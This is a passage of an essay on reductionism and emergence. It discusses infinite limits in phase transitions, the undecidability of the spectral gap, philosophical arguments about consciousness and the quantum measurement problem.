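For a simple chain of spins with no outside field, physicists can do this exactly by keeping every second spin and summing over the possible states of the rest. If neighbouring spins have a correlation of 0.9, neighbours among the remaining spins have a correlation of 0.9², or 0.81. Further rounds give 0.66, 0.43, 0.19 and 0.03. Any correlation below 1 shrinks towards zero in this way, so the chain doesn't become a magnet at any temperature above absolute zero.

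In two or three dimensions, there is a critical temperature at which the interactions approach a *fixed point*, a set of values that further rounds leave unchanged. Most differences between materials shrink with each round. A difference that halves each time falls below a thousandth of its original size after ten rounds. A few quantities grow, such as the outside field and the distance from the critical temperature, and how fast they grow determines β. Materials that differ only in features that shrink reach the same fixed point and so have the same β.

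### Do infinite limits defeat reduction?

The philosopher Robert Batterman thinks that this explanation counts against reduction. At the critical temperature, the correlation length, which is the distance over which spins affect one another, becomes infinite, and this can happen only in an infinite system. The free energy of a finite system, however large, has no singularity, meaning a point where it stops being smooth. In *Emergence, Singularities, and Symmetry Breaking* (2009), Batterman argues that these singularities are crucial to our understanding of some emergent features of the world. If they are essential to the explanation and no finite collection of atoms has them, it is hard to see how facts about finitely many atoms could be enough. He adds that separate full calculations for xenon and a magnet would not explain why their differences do not matter.

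In 2005 Batterman also wrote of "genuine physical discontinuities" in real systems. In *Less is Different*, Butterfield (2011) quotes this phrase and Batterman's later admission that he had spoken "rather sloppily" and should have referred to a qualitative change at a certain scale. The correction was necessary because water in a kettle consists of finitely many molecules.

Butterfield answers the rest of the argument with two claims. First, physicists can deduce the sharp jump by taking the limit, so emergence and reduction occur together. Second, a weaker version of the jump already exists in finite systems, and this version is the physically real one. For large finite N, a magnet's curve is already very close to the infinite system's curve, which has the jump. The change at infinity looks mysterious only if we ask just whether the curve has a jump, because the answer is "no" for every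 finite N and "yes" for an infinite one. *Becoming Large, Becoming Infinite* (Lavis, Kühn and Frigg, 2021) likewise describes phase transitions in large finite systems as "incipient singularities".

A definition of phase transitions should allow a finite system, such as a kettle of water, to boil. Butterfield and Bouatta adopt Paul Mainwood's proposal that a finite system has a phase transition if its free energy would have a singularity in the infinite limit. Mainwood also allows a requirement that the system be large enough, so that four spins in a square need not count. This requirement is vague, but the ordinary concept of boiling is vague too.

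Finite theory also predicts where the infinite description fails. Near the critical temperature, a sample behaves as if it were infinite until the correlation length approaches the sample's size. Peaks then level off, although the infinite theory predicts that they rise without limit. In xenon, the correlation length reaches 100 nanometres when the temperature is within about 4 parts in 100,000 of the critical value, but it would reach a centimetre only within a trillionth of that value. Departures from the infinite theory are therefore too small to see in an ordinary flask but measurable in very thin layers. If real systems needed an actual infinity to have phase transitions, these departures would be hard to explain.

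Norton notes in *Confusions over Reduction and Emergence in the Physics of Phase Transitions* that one group of philosophers sees phase transitions as a successful reduction and another as a clear case of emergence. His *Infinite Idealizations* traces the dispute to two meanings of "level", one contrasting molecules with thermodynamics and the other contrasting systems of few components with systems of many. Both groups can be right, because a theory of many molecules can yield the laws of boiling even though a few molecules do nothing like boiling.

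Patricia Palacios argued in 2019 that phase transitions fit a combination of Nagel's model of reduction, which relies on deduction, and Nickles's, which relies on limits. She also pointed out that gradual transitions involve a second infinity, the number of rounds of renormalisation, which most participants in the debate had overlooked. In practice, though, a finite number of rounds is enough to make most differences negligible.

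Batterman's point about universality is the strongest part of his case, because separate calculations for xenon and a magnet would leave their similarity unexplained. But renormalisation is itself a calculation about the lower level. It starts from interactions between spins or molecules and shows which of their features stop mattering at larger scales. In *Universality Reduced* (2019), the philosopher Alexander Franklin argues that even the key assumption, that a system at its critical point looks the same at every scale, can be explained in lower-level terms. He would still keep the higher-level explanation because it picks out what the different materials share, and reductionists can keep it too.

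### A property that no general method can derive

All these replies assume that physicists can take the infinite limit and work out the answer. For some systems they cannot. *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap* (Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf, 2015) considers square grids of identical quantum particles that interact with their neighbours according to the same rule everywhere. The *spectral gap* is the energy difference between such a system's lowest state and its next one. As the grid grows without limit, the gap may stay above some fixed size, or the energies may merge into a continuous range. The paper proves that no algorithm can determine, for every interaction rule, which of these happens.

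Their proof uses the halting problem, which Alan Turing showed in 1936 to be unsolvable: no algorithm can determine, for every computer program, whether it eventually stops. Cubitt and colleagues designed an interaction rule for each whole number n, so that the grid's lowest-energy state contains a record of a computer running on input n. They gave the stopped state a little extra energy. They also designed the interactions to produce a never-repeating pattern of squares of ever larger sizes, with a copy of the computation along the edge of each square. If the computer stops, a fixed fraction of the copies gain energy, and the total grows with the grid. A further step turns this difference in energy into a difference in the gap, so that the infinite grid has a gap if the computer stops on input n and has none if it runs forever. An algorithm that could always determine whether the grid has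 a gap would therefore solve the halting problem.

The result depends on the system being infinitely large. A ten-by-ten grid of particles with two states each has 2¹⁰⁰ states, or about 10³⁰. That is far too many for a real computer, but a long enough calculation could still find the gap to any accuracy. The difficulty is extrapolating from finite grids to an infinite one. A grid may seem to have no gap as it grows, until one suddenly appears at some enormous size that no algorithm can predict in general.

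This can affect attempts to work out a large sample's properties from calculations on small samples. But the known examples are highly artificial, and some are fragile. Johannes Bausch and colleagues extended the theorem to one-dimensional chains in 2020. *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D* (Castilla-Castellano and Lucia, 2026) shows that adding an arbitrarily small term to those chains' interactions makes the question answerable by a finite calculation. The original design divides the chain into segments and relies on an exact cancellation of energies, which leaves a tiny energy bonus for each segment. For a segment of ten particles, the bonus is at most 2⁻¹⁰²⁴ units, or about 10⁻³⁰⁸, so almost any imperfection would outweigh it. The two-dimensional grids rely on a rigid pattern of squares instead of such a cancellation, so it is unclear whether they are equally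 fragile.

The definition of the gap also matters. *The bulk spectral gap is certifiable from above but uncomputable from below* (2026) concerns a version of the gap inside an infinite material, away from any edges. An algorithm can produce upper limits that converge on the true value, but no general algorithm can do the same with lower limits. So physicists could prove that a gap is smaller than a given number without having a general way to prove that it is greater than zero.

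Cubitt and colleagues also proved that, for any consistent set of axioms that a computer could list, there are grids for which the axioms neither prove nor disprove that a gap exists. In their construction, all of these grids lack a gap, because if the computer corresponding to a grid stopped, its finitely many steps would prove that the grid has one. Physicists have nevertheless settled the question for many individual systems, and the theorem gives no reason to think that the mass gap in Yang-Mills theory cannot be proved.

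If strong emergence means only that nobody can deduce a higher-level truth from a fixed set of axioms, the absence of a gap in these grids would qualify. But so would many truths of arithmetic and the fate of some patterns in the Game of Life, where no general method can decide whether a pattern will ever die out. The interactions between particles still determine whether the infinite grid has a gap, and no extra force is involved. The theorem does refute an overambitious version of the explanatory claim, in which one method could derive every higher-level fact about every possible system, including infinite ones. Reductionists can give that up and still hold that the laws and the arrangement of the parts are enough to explain the behaviour of each finite piece of matter.

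## Can consciousness be explained by brain processes?

Scientists explain boiling, magnetism and cell division, which are all things that matter does, by showing how smaller parts produce them. Conscious experience seems to involve something more. A headache, for example, makes people frown and look for aspirin, but it also hurts. In 1974 the philosopher Thomas Nagel (not Ernest Nagel, who developed the model of reduction) wrote that a creature is conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature. Philosophers call the felt qualities of experience, such as the painfulness of pain and the look of red, *qualia*.

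### What a causal role leaves out

Levine (1983), in *Materialism and Qualia*, compared the claim that heat is the motion of molecules with the claim that pain is the firing of C-fibres. C-fibres are thin nerve fibres that carry pain signals, and philosophers use them as a stand-in for whatever brain process goes with pain. He argued that people think of heat only as something that does certain things, so the motion of molecules explains it completely. This is why functional reduction works for temperature.

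C-fibres explain a good deal about pain too. A pin excites nerve endings, these excite the C-fibres, and the arm pulls back. But this account doesn't explain why pain feels the way it does. As far as anyone can tell from the firing, the same firing could have come with a different feeling, or with none. Levine called this the *explanatory gap*. He concluded only that materialists have left something unexplained, not that materialism is false.

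One could reply that every explanation stops somewhere, and that we can accept the link between C-fibres and pain as a brute fact, just as physicists accept the strength of gravity. Levine answered that brute facts belong in fundamental physics. Consciousness appears only in highly organised systems, and a materialist should expect facts about those systems to follow from facts about their parts. This is a serious difficulty for reductionists, because a brute link between brains and feelings would closely resemble the special laws for wholes that Broad believed in.

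The gap also makes it hard to know which creatures feel pain. Levine imagined aliens with hydraulic nervous systems, in which "D-valves" open when something injures them. The aliens feel no pain if pain is the firing of C-fibres, but they do feel it if pain is either C-fibres firing or D-valves opening. Levine could think of no evidence that would decide between these hypotheses. By contrast, physicists could extend the concept of temperature from gases to crystals and light by checking whether some property of each played the same role.

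In *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, Chalmers (2002) distinguishes the "easy problems" of consciousness from the "hard problem". The easy problems include how the brain tells stimuli apart, reports on its own states and controls behaviour. Scientists haven't solved them, but they know that a solution would be a mechanism that performs the function in question. The hard problem is why any of this comes with experience. Chalmers doubts that neuroscience will solve it. He argues that physical accounts explain only structure and function, and that this is not enough to explain experience.

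Even Jaegwon Kim, who championed functional reduction, came to think that it cannot fully explain consciousness. In *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough* (2005), he held that beliefs and desires can be reduced because they can be defined by their causal roles. He thought the same of the similarities and differences between experiences, since they affect what people can do. Someone who sees red and green as different, for example, can sort tomatoes by ripeness. But someone whose experiences of red and green had been swapped from birth would sort the tomatoes just as well. Kim concluded that the qualities of the experiences themselves cannot be functionally reduced, and that physicalism is therefore not quite the whole truth.

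Daniel Dennett, who denied that there is a hard problem, compared its defenders to vitalists, who might have insisted on a "hard problem" of life. Chalmers replies that vitalists were asking a different question. They doubted that physical mechanisms could make organisms grow, develop and reproduce, but few thought anything about life would remain unexplained once those mechanisms were found. Hans Driesch's argument from sea urchins fits this description, since he claimed that no machine could do what an embryo does. The defeat of vitalism is therefore a weaker precedent than reductionists often suppose, though it does show that people can be wrongly confident that no physical explanation is possible.

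### Mary and the zombies

Broad had already argued in 1925 that a "mathematical archangel" who knew everything about the structure of ammonia could not deduce its smell. In 1982 Frank Jackson gave the argument its best-known form. He imagined Mary, a neuroscientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She has learned every physical fact about colour vision but has never seen a colour. Then she leaves the room and sees something red.

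1. Before she leaves, Mary knows all the physical facts about seeing red.
2. On leaving, she learns a further fact, what it is like to see red. Dennett and David Lewis deny this step.
3. So not all facts are physical facts. Physicalists who accept step 2 deny that this follows, because Mary may have learned an old fact in a new way.

Dennett imagined someone trying to trick Mary by showing her a blue banana first. He thought she would spot the trick at once, because she knows exactly how her brain responds to blue and to yellow. In his view, people think she would learn something only because they can't really imagine knowing all the physical facts. This is a fair warning about thought experiments, but being able to name a colour after seeing it is not the same as having known beforehand what seeing it would be like.

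Lewis held that Mary gains the ability to recognise, remember and imagine red, much as someone who learns to ride a bicycle gains a skill. That is surely part of what happens, but Mary can also wonder whether other people's experience of red is like hers, and that seems to be a question about a fact.

The example has a real-life parallel. Chalmers mentions Knut Nordby, a Norwegian scientist who studied the physiology of colour vision although his eyes had no cones, the cells that detect colour. Jackson later changed his mind, and Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Phenomenal Concepts and Phenomenal Knowledge* lists him among the physicalists who reply to his own argument.

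Chalmers's second and best-known argument concerns zombies. In philosophy, a *zombie* is a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a conscious person that has no experience. It behaves exactly like the person and even complains of headaches. Let P be the complete physical truth about the universe and Q any truth about experience, such as the fact that someone is in pain.

1. It is conceivable that P is true and Q is false. Dennett denies this step.
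2. If this is conceivable, it is possible. Physicalists who accept the explanatory gap usually deny this step.
3. If it is possible, consciousness is something over and above the physical. Most physicalists accept this step, because on their view the physical facts leave nothing else to settle.
4. So consciousness is something over and above the physical.

Chalmers argues that if God could have made a physical copy of our universe without consciousness, then making the physical part of our universe wasn't enough to produce consciousness. The argument doesn't require zombies to exist, and Chalmers thinks the laws of nature probably rule them out, as they rule out perpetual motion machines.

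Dennett thought that people who claim to imagine a zombie haven't imagined it in enough detail. He compared them to someone who claims to imagine an unhealthy body whose organs all work perfectly. The contradiction in that example is easy to identify, but nobody has found one in the description of a zombie, so his objection is still unproven.

Those who deny step 2 often cite water. It seems conceivable that water is not H₂O, but if water is H₂O, then it could not have been anything else. Saul Kripke, who developed this view of identity, explained that people who think they are imagining water without H₂O are really imagining some other possible liquid that looks and tastes like water. He argued that no similar explanation works for the impression that pain and a brain state could exist separately, because anything that feels like pain is pain. Chalmers adds that someone who knew all the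 facts about particles could work out that water is H₂O, but not that a certain brain state hurts.

Step 2 has another weakness. People can suppose that an unproved arithmetic statement is true or that it is false, although one of these is impossible. Chalmers therefore counts something as conceivable only if even ideal reasoning would not rule it out. That makes step 2 more plausible but step 1 harder to establish, since nobody has reasoned ideally about a complete description of a brain.

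### Two ways of thinking about one state

Many physicalists accept that the gap is real but think it comes from our concepts. On this view, Mary has two ways of thinking about a single brain state, and one of them is available only to people who have been in that state. Philosophers call this reply the *phenomenal concept strategy*.

The phenomenal concept strategy comes in several versions. Brian Loar compared concepts of experience to the concept someone has of a kind of cactus when they can recognise it as "one of those" without knowing any botany. John Perry compared them to the concept "now". A person could know everything that ever happens, with dates, and still not know what time it is now, but nobody concludes that "now" refers to a non-physical time.

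Balog (2012, *In Defense of the Phenomenal Concept Strategy*) prefers an account on which the concept of an experience contains that experience. When Mary thinks about the red she is seeing, her present experience is part of the thought, much as a quoted word is part of the sentence that quotes it. Reading about neurons doesn't give her the experience, so it can't give her the thought. On this account, the gap would arise even if the experience were a brain state, and a physicalist could predict it.

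In *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*, Chalmers (2006) argues that no version of the physicalist's appeal to a special feature of people's concepts can work. Let C be the claim that people's concepts have whatever feature the physicalist proposes.

1. Either we can conceive of physical duplicates of ourselves that lack this feature, or we can't.
2. If we can, physics doesn't explain C, and the gap has only moved from experience to concepts.
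3. If we can't, zombies have the feature too. But a zombie version of Mary would learn nothing about what red is like, because there is nothing it is like for her. The feature therefore doesn't explain what Mary learns.
4. Either way, the strategy fails.

Balog accepts most of this but denies that it harms physicalism. She points out that one can describe the special feature in two ways. Physics can explain the feature when it is described in terms of neuroscience, but that description doesn't make clear why Mary learns anything. Describing it in terms of experience does explain what she learns, but then physics can't explain the feature. If both descriptions refer to the same fact, as physicalists believe, Chalmers has found another gap between descriptions. To show a gap in nature, he still needs the disputed step from what is conceivable to what is possible. Murillo-Lara objects instead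 to Chalmers's third step, arguing that zombies can't share our knowledge because they lack a kind of mental state we have, and that a fair comparison would need creatures with all our psychological attributes.

Balog's answer is good, but it only defends physicalism. She says herself that reasoning alone cannot force either side to change its view. A positive reason to identify pain with a brain state has to come from elsewhere, such as the causal argument.

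This reply protects the reductionists' ontological claim, since experiences can still be brain states. But it weakens their explanatory claim, because these physicalists concede that Mary could not have worked out what red is like. David Papineau and others argue that identities need no explanation. Chalmers answers that this identity, unlike that of water with H₂O, doesn't follow from the physical facts, so the physicalist has to add it as a basic principle, which he considers effectively a law of nature. Reductionists who give this reply can still hold that every brain event has a complete physical explanation, but not that every truth about it follows from a physical description.

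### Is felt experience an illusion?

Illusionists avoid this exception by denying that there are any qualia to explain. Keith Frankish, who gave the view its name, accepts that people have pains in the sense of states that warn of damage and make them cry out, but denies that these states have the private, indescribable qualities that introspection seems to reveal. Dennett compared introspection to a computer's desktop, where documents appear to be in yellow folders although there are no such folders among the circuits. Instead of the hard problem, illusionists try to explain why brains represent themselves as having qualia, which is an easy problem in Chalmers's sense.

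The best argument made by sceptics about qualia starts from causal closure. If physical causes account for every movement of people's lips and fingers, they also account for everything people have said and written about qualia. A zombie Chalmers, physically identical to the real one but without qualia, would have written the same books. People's reports would then be the same whether or not qualia existed, which makes the reports poor evidence for them. Chalmers replies that this removes only the evidence from other people's behaviour, and that each person still has the evidence of her own experience.

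In *What Is at Stake in Illusionism?*, James Tartaglia agrees with Frankish that physicalists have to call consciousness an illusion. He argues that people understand the red in their experience by contrasting it with anything physical, so nothing physical could match their idea of it. But he rejects the physicalist version of illusionism. Someone who closes her eyes and seems to see a red patch judges that something red is present to her. On Frankish's account, her brain causes this judgement, but she has no evidence for it. Tartaglia compares such a judgement to the involuntary outbursts of Tourette's syndrome.

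He also thinks that illusionists undermine physics, because scientists built it on observation. Similarly, if a book central to Egyptology proved completely unreliable, Egyptologists would have to doubt much of what they believed. This objection is weaker, because a physicist reading a dial needs her visual states to differ when the pointer moves, and illusionists agree that they do.

The harder problem for illusionists is that ordinary illusions are experiences. When a straight stick looks bent in water, the viewer really does have the experience of seeing a bent stick. If a man with toothache only seems to himself to be in pain, that appears to be just as bad as being in pain. Illusionists have to say that "seeming" is only a tendency to judge and react in certain ways. That would make the explanatory claim true of consciousness too, but most people find this account of seeming incredible.

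### Adding experience to physics

Those who think the gap is a gap in nature have to say what physics leaves out. *Property dualists* believe that brains have basic experiential properties as well as physical ones, and that new laws of nature connect the two. They don't believe in souls. Gertler compares these laws to a séance in which lighting candles and reciting certain words always summoned a ghost. The ghost would appear lawfully without being physical. The existing equations of physics stay the same unless experiences have effects. In that case the equations must change somewhere in the brain, and a few theorists have looked for room for such effects in the rules of quantum measurement.

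*Russellian monists* take their idea from Bertrand Russell's *The Analysis of Matter* (1927). Physicists describe an electron's mass and charge by their effects, such as resisting acceleration and repelling other electrons, but don't describe the underlying nature that produces these effects. Russellian monists suggest that this nature is either a simple form of experience or something that yields experience when suitably combined. The first option is a form of *panpsychism*. Both options leave the equations of physics unchanged, and experience is no longer a by-product that does nothing, because it belongs to what produces physical effects.

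Like reductionism, panpsychism explains a person's experience by the properties of smaller things. But panpsychists must also explain how the experiences of those smaller things combine. William James pointed out in 1890 that if twelve men each think of one word of a sentence, nobody thinks the whole sentence. Unless panpsychists can explain how the experiences of countless particles make up one headache, they have replaced one explanatory gap with another.

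Clark (2021) points out in *Consciousness, Emergence, and the Limits of Poetic Naturalism* that there is also no observational evidence that particles have experiences. The available evidence ties consciousness to certain kinds of perception and thought. Carroll considers it self-undermining to add mental aspects that leave all physical behaviour unchanged. A Russellian monist can answer that without some inner nature there would be nothing to behave, but the behaviour does not show that this nature is experiential.

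Carroll thinks that consciousness is weakly emergent and that talk of experiences is a useful higher-level way of describing physical processes. Clark objects that this leaves out the explanation. Chemists can explain how the bonds in a frying pan's coating keep food from sticking, but nobody can explain pain in terms of neurons in a similar way. Carroll expects such an explanation because of the past success of physics, which shows why one might look for a physical explanation of experience but doesn't supply any part of it.

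### How closely experience depends on the brain

Whatever the explanation, experience depends on the brain in great detail. In 2009 Michel Desmurget and colleagues stimulated the brains of seven patients awake during surgery. A weak current in the parietal cortex made patients want to move an arm or a foot, or to speak. A stronger current made them believe they had done so, although their muscles had stayed still. When the surgeons stimulated a region further forward, patients moved their limbs or mouths but denied having moved.

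Damage to the brain can remove one kind of experience and leave others. Some people with injuries to a small region on the underside of the visual cortex see only in shades of grey, though their eyes are healthy, and a few report that they can no longer even imagine colours. In *blindsight*, people with damage to the primary visual cortex say that they see nothing in part of their visual field, but when pressed to guess, they can often point to a light there. The number of neurons matters less for consciousness than what they do. The cerebellum, at the back of the head, contains about 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, yet people who lose it become clumsy but remain conscious.

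Researchers can estimate whether an unresponsive person is conscious. They send a magnetic pulse into the cortex, record the electrical response across the scalp, and measure how far a computer can compress the recording. The recording compresses well in deep sleep, when the response is usually simple or stays local, and less well in a waking brain, where the response is widespread and varied.

In 2016 Silvia Casarotto and colleagues tested this index on 150 people who could say, at the time or afterwards, whether they had been conscious. A single cut-off, 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, separated the conscious from the unconscious in every case. People under ketamine, who lay as still as people under other anaesthetics but reported vivid dreams on waking, scored above it. The team then tested 43 patients diagnosed as being in a vegetative state, and nine scored in the conscious range.

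These findings are strong evidence against a soul that thinks and feels by itself and uses the brain only to receive signals and move the body. Such a soul should still be able to imagine colours after an injury to the visual cortex, and should stay awake under an anaesthetic. But the findings hardly help to decide between physicalism and property dualism, because property dualists also think that laws link each experience to a brain state, and so expect the same results.

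### Testing two theories of consciousness

Neuroscientists disagree about which brain processes matter for consciousness. According to *global neuronal workspace theory*, a person becomes conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely. The prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, plays a leading part in this broadcast. *Integrated information theory* equates consciousness with a network's power to influence itself as a whole. Its supporters expect to find the relevant network mainly at the back of the cortex.

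Supporters of both theories agreed to a joint test, run by researchers who favoured neither. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) set out the plan before the results were known, and *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reported the outcome. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. The team scanned 120 of them with functional MRI, recorded magnetic fields from the brains of 102, and recorded from electrodes inside the skulls of 34 patients. Everyone could see the pictures clearly, so a failed prediction could not be blamed on weak stimuli.

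The team first asked where the brain holds information about what a person sees. A computer could tell faces from objects with more than 95 per cent accuracy using data from electrodes at the back of the cortex, and with about 70 per cent accuracy using data from prefrontal electrodes. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Both results fitted the theories. Participants also saw which way each face was turned, but the electrodes and functional MRI showed this information only at the back of the cortex. That was a problem for workspace theorists, who hold that the prefrontal cortex should carry what people are conscious of.

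The team next tested what happens in the brain while a picture stays in view. Integrated information theorists predicted activity at the back of the brain that lasts as long as the picture. The team found it, but at only 25 of 657 electrodes, and information about which way a face was turned faded after about half a second. Workspace theorists predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when the picture appears and another when it disappears. In the main analysis, none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed both. In a further search, the team found one that did, but the bursts came earlier than predicted.

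Finally, the team looked for synchronized activity between brain regions. Integrated information theorists predicted lasting synchrony among regions at the back of the brain, but the team found only brief links. Workspace theorists predicted a brief link between the prefrontal cortex and the areas that respond to faces or objects. The measure chosen in advance did not show this link in the predicted form, but another measure did.

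Each theory failed at an important point, but neither has been ruled out. Ferrante and colleagues note that theorists could revise their claims about which brain regions are involved and keep the core of their theory. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026), in *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, add that other theories share some of the failed predictions, so the results count against those theories too. The same two theories also face tests in mice and non-human primates, and Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) set out the methods in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. Experimenters can control an animal's neurons far more precisely than a person's, but they have to infer the animal's experience from its behaviour.

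Even complete success would not have closed the explanatory gap. If every workspace prediction had come true, neuroscientists would know that people become conscious of a face when the brain broadcasts information about it, but they could still ask why broadcasting feels like anything. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige similarly write that we learn nothing directly about felt experience by explaining access, meaning which information becomes widely available. Integrated information theorists do address felt experience, but they assume from the start that it is identical to a certain structure of causes. Experiments can show which bridge law between brain and experience fits best without showing why it holds.

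### What philosophers believe

In 2020 David Bourget and Chalmers surveyed 1,785 philosophers, most of them in English-speaking countries. About 52 per cent accepted or leaned towards physicalism about the mind, and 32 per cent non-physicalism. On consciousness, about 33 per cent favoured functionalism, 22 per cent dualism, 13 per cent the identity of experiences with brain states, 8 per cent panpsychism and 5 per cent eliminativism, the position closest to illusionism. About 62 per cent thought there is a hard problem of consciousness, and 30 per cent thought there isn't.

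Sixteen per cent said that zombies are inconceivable, 24 per cent that they are possible, and 37 per cent that they are conceivable but impossible. So the most popular answer preserves reductionists' ontological claim but implies that nobody could deduce experience from physics.

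## Does the quantum measurement problem count against reductionism?

Reductionists expect explanations to end in physics, but physicists disagree about what happens when someone measures a particle. The basic equation of quantum mechanics seems to imply that measurements have no single result. Textbooks avoid this by adding a separate rule for measurement. That should worry a reductionist, because a measuring device is a large object made of atoms and should not need a separate rule.

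### Three claims that cannot all be true

An electron has a property that physicists call spin, which a device can measure as up (↑) or down (↓). The electron's quantum state can also be a *superposition*, a combination of the two. Suppose a perfect device starts in the state READY, and its pointer moves to "UP" for an electron with spin up and to "DOWN" for one with spin down. The Schrödinger equation is linear, so a combination of two starting states evolves into the same combination of their results. For an electron in an equal superposition, this gives

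Before: (↑ + ↓)/√2 × READY

After: (↑ × "UP" + ↓ × "DOWN")/√2

The final state contains both readings equally, but a physicist who looks at the pointer sees only one. Over many runs, she sees "UP" about half the time. *Born's rule* gives the probability of each reading as the square of the number in front of it, here (1/√2)² = ½. In 1935 Schrödinger illustrated the conflict by imagining a device that kills a cat or spares it depending on the result.

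Maudlin (1995), in *Three Measurement Problems*, reduced the difficulty to three claims that cannot all be true:

1. The quantum state specifies all of a system's physical properties.
2. The quantum state always evolves according to a linear equation, such as Schrödinger's.
3. Measurements have single, definite outcomes.

In Bohm's theory the quantum state is incomplete, in spontaneous collapse theories it does not always evolve linearly, and in the many-worlds theory measurements do not have single outcomes.

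### What decoherence explains

The parts of a superposition can interfere, as water waves do when they add up in some places and cancel in others. Nobody sees this happen to a pointer, and *decoherence* explains why. When an air molecule bounces off the pointer, its later path depends on where the pointer was. Each collision multiplies the interference by a factor that gets smaller as the molecule's two possible paths become less alike. If that factor is 0.99, a thousand collisions reduce the interference to 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004 per cent, of its original strength. In ordinary air, a pointer is hit far more often than that in a millionth of a second.

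This explanation uses only the Schrödinger equation, so it is a success for reductionism. But the two readings have only stopped interfering with each other, and both are still in the quantum state.

Some physicists think that decoherence solves the whole problem, because it leaves the pointer with the same mathematical description as a pointer that is definitely in one of two positions, with a 50 per cent chance of each. Maudlin replies that someone who doesn't know where a pointer is should use that description, but it doesn't follow that the pointer has a definite position whenever the description applies. If the quantum state is complete, there is nothing further to know. He is right, so decoherence solves the problem only when combined with one of the three theories.

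### Explaining measurement from below

In 1952 David Bohm revived Louis de Broglie's idea that particles always have definite positions and that the quantum state guides them. Suppose a magnet splits a particle's wave into an upper and a lower part. The particle's starting position in the wave determines which part it ends up in. The particles in the pointer then follow the corresponding part of their own wave. The other part is empty, and because of decoherence it has no further noticeable effect on them. To recover Born's rule, Bohm's followers must make an assumption about how the particles' starting positions are distributed, much as deriving Boltzmann's equation requires an assumption about the starting state of a gas.

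Giancarlo Ghirardi, Alberto Rimini and Tullio Weber proposed the first detailed collapse theory in 1986. In their theory, each particle has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶ per second of collapsing into a region about 10⁻⁷ metres wide. A lone particle would collapse on average once in about 300 million years, but a pointer with 10²³ particles undergoes about ten million collapses a second. One collapse is enough to fix the pointer's reading, because the pointer's particles are either all at "UP" or all at "DOWN". The pointer therefore settles on a reading in about a ten-millionth of a second.

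Hugh Everett's many-worlds theory of 1957 adds nothing to the Schrödinger equation. The measuring device ends in a superposition, and so does the physicist who reads it. One version of her sees "UP" and another sees "DOWN". After decoherence the versions no longer affect each other, so each in effect lives in a separate world.

Probability is the main difficulty for this theory. If the electron starts in the state (√3/2)↑ + ½↓, Born's rule gives "UP" a probability of ¾ and "DOWN" ¼. But in this theory both readings occur, just as they do when the probabilities are equal, so Maudlin argues that the numbers have nothing to refer to. David Deutsch and David Wallace answer that a rational person who is about to split into several versions should bet according to Born's rule. Critics object that advice about betting does not explain why physicists have observed the frequencies they have.

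Measurement does not appear in the basic laws of any of these theories. In each of them, a measuring device behaves as it does because of laws that apply to all matter, as reductionists' explanatory claim requires. Bohm's theory and the collapse theories need new physics, but only at the lowest level. The measurement problem therefore differs from the problem of consciousness, for which nobody has a mechanism. Physicists have three candidate theories to explain measurement, though they don't know which, if any, is true.

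### Giving measurement or the mind a basic role

In the standard textbook account, which John von Neumann set out in 1932, the quantum state follows the Schrödinger equation until someone makes a measurement, and then it jumps to one outcome. If this jump is a basic law, large measuring devices affect particles in a way that does not follow from how particles behave when no one is measuring them. That would be strong emergence of the kind C. D. Broad described.

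But the law is too vague to count as a discovery, because it does not specify which interactions are measurements. Maudlin compares it to saying that the usual equation holds except when it is cloudy, without saying how many clouds or what kind. According to *Bohrification* (2016), Niels Bohr in effect answered that an interaction becomes a measurement once someone describes the device in classical terms, even though the device is ultimately a quantum system. On that reading, measurement is special because of how people describe devices, and this is no evidence that devices obey laws of their own.

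A bolder proposal is that consciousness causes the collapse. In 1961 Eugene Wigner imagined a friend who makes a measurement and reports the result later. Wigner found it absurd that the friend would be in a superposition until then, and concluded that conscious beings must play a different role in quantum mechanics from inanimate devices. *The Measurement Problem Is the "Measurement" Problem* (2018) quotes his 1963 complaint that physicists treat a measurement as complete before the information reaches anyone's mind, because they cannot follow it that far. Wigner later gave up the proposal, but David Chalmers and Kelvin McQueen have recently developed a version of it.

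If they are right, both of reductionists' claims are probably false, and so is causal closure, since a non-physical mind would change what particles do. No experiment supports the idea, but none clearly refutes it either, because decoherence hides the difference between a pointer that collapsed by itself and one that collapsed when somebody looked. John Bell mocked the idea in 1990 by asking whether the universe had to wait to collapse until the first single-celled creature appeared, or until someone had a PhD. His objection is serious because astronomers and geologists describe billions of years of definite events before there were any minds. Supporters can reply that the early universe stayed in a superposition until somebody observed its traces, but they have no independent reason to think so.

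Other physicists avoid the problem by reinterpreting the quantum state. According to Scientific American's *Physicists Can't Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality*, QBists hold that an observation is personal to the "agent" who makes it. For them, a quantum state expresses that agent's expectations, and collapse is only a change in those expectations. This removes the conflict, but quantum theory then no longer describes a lower level from which anyone could derive chemistry. A QBist can still be a reductionist, but she cannot use quantum states as the base.

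Carlo Rovelli's relational view, from 1996, is easier to combine with reductionism. On this view, quantum states describe one system in relation to another, which can be any physical system, so neither minds nor laboratories are basic. But an outcome may then be definite for one system and not for another. Healey (2018), in *Quantum Theory and the Limits of Objectivity*, examines three arguments that if the linear equation applies to everything, some well-conducted measurements lack definite physical outcomes. He finds that two of them depend on assumptions about measurements that were never performed, but he accepts the remaining one as a reason to reconsider how objective outcomes are. If outcomes are relative, reductionists would have to give up the idea that everything supervenes on a single set of physical facts.

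### Entangled wholes

Quantum theory also raises a difficulty that does not depend on measurement. Two electrons can share a state that does not divide into one state for each, and physicists then call them *entangled*. Two examples are

singlet: (↑↓ − ↓↑)/√2

triplet: (↑↓ + ↓↑)/√2

(The triplet family has three members, and this one has zero spin along the vertical axis.) Measuring only one electron cannot distinguish the two states. In both, that electron's spin state is the identity matrix divided by 2, so a measurement in any direction gives each result half the time.

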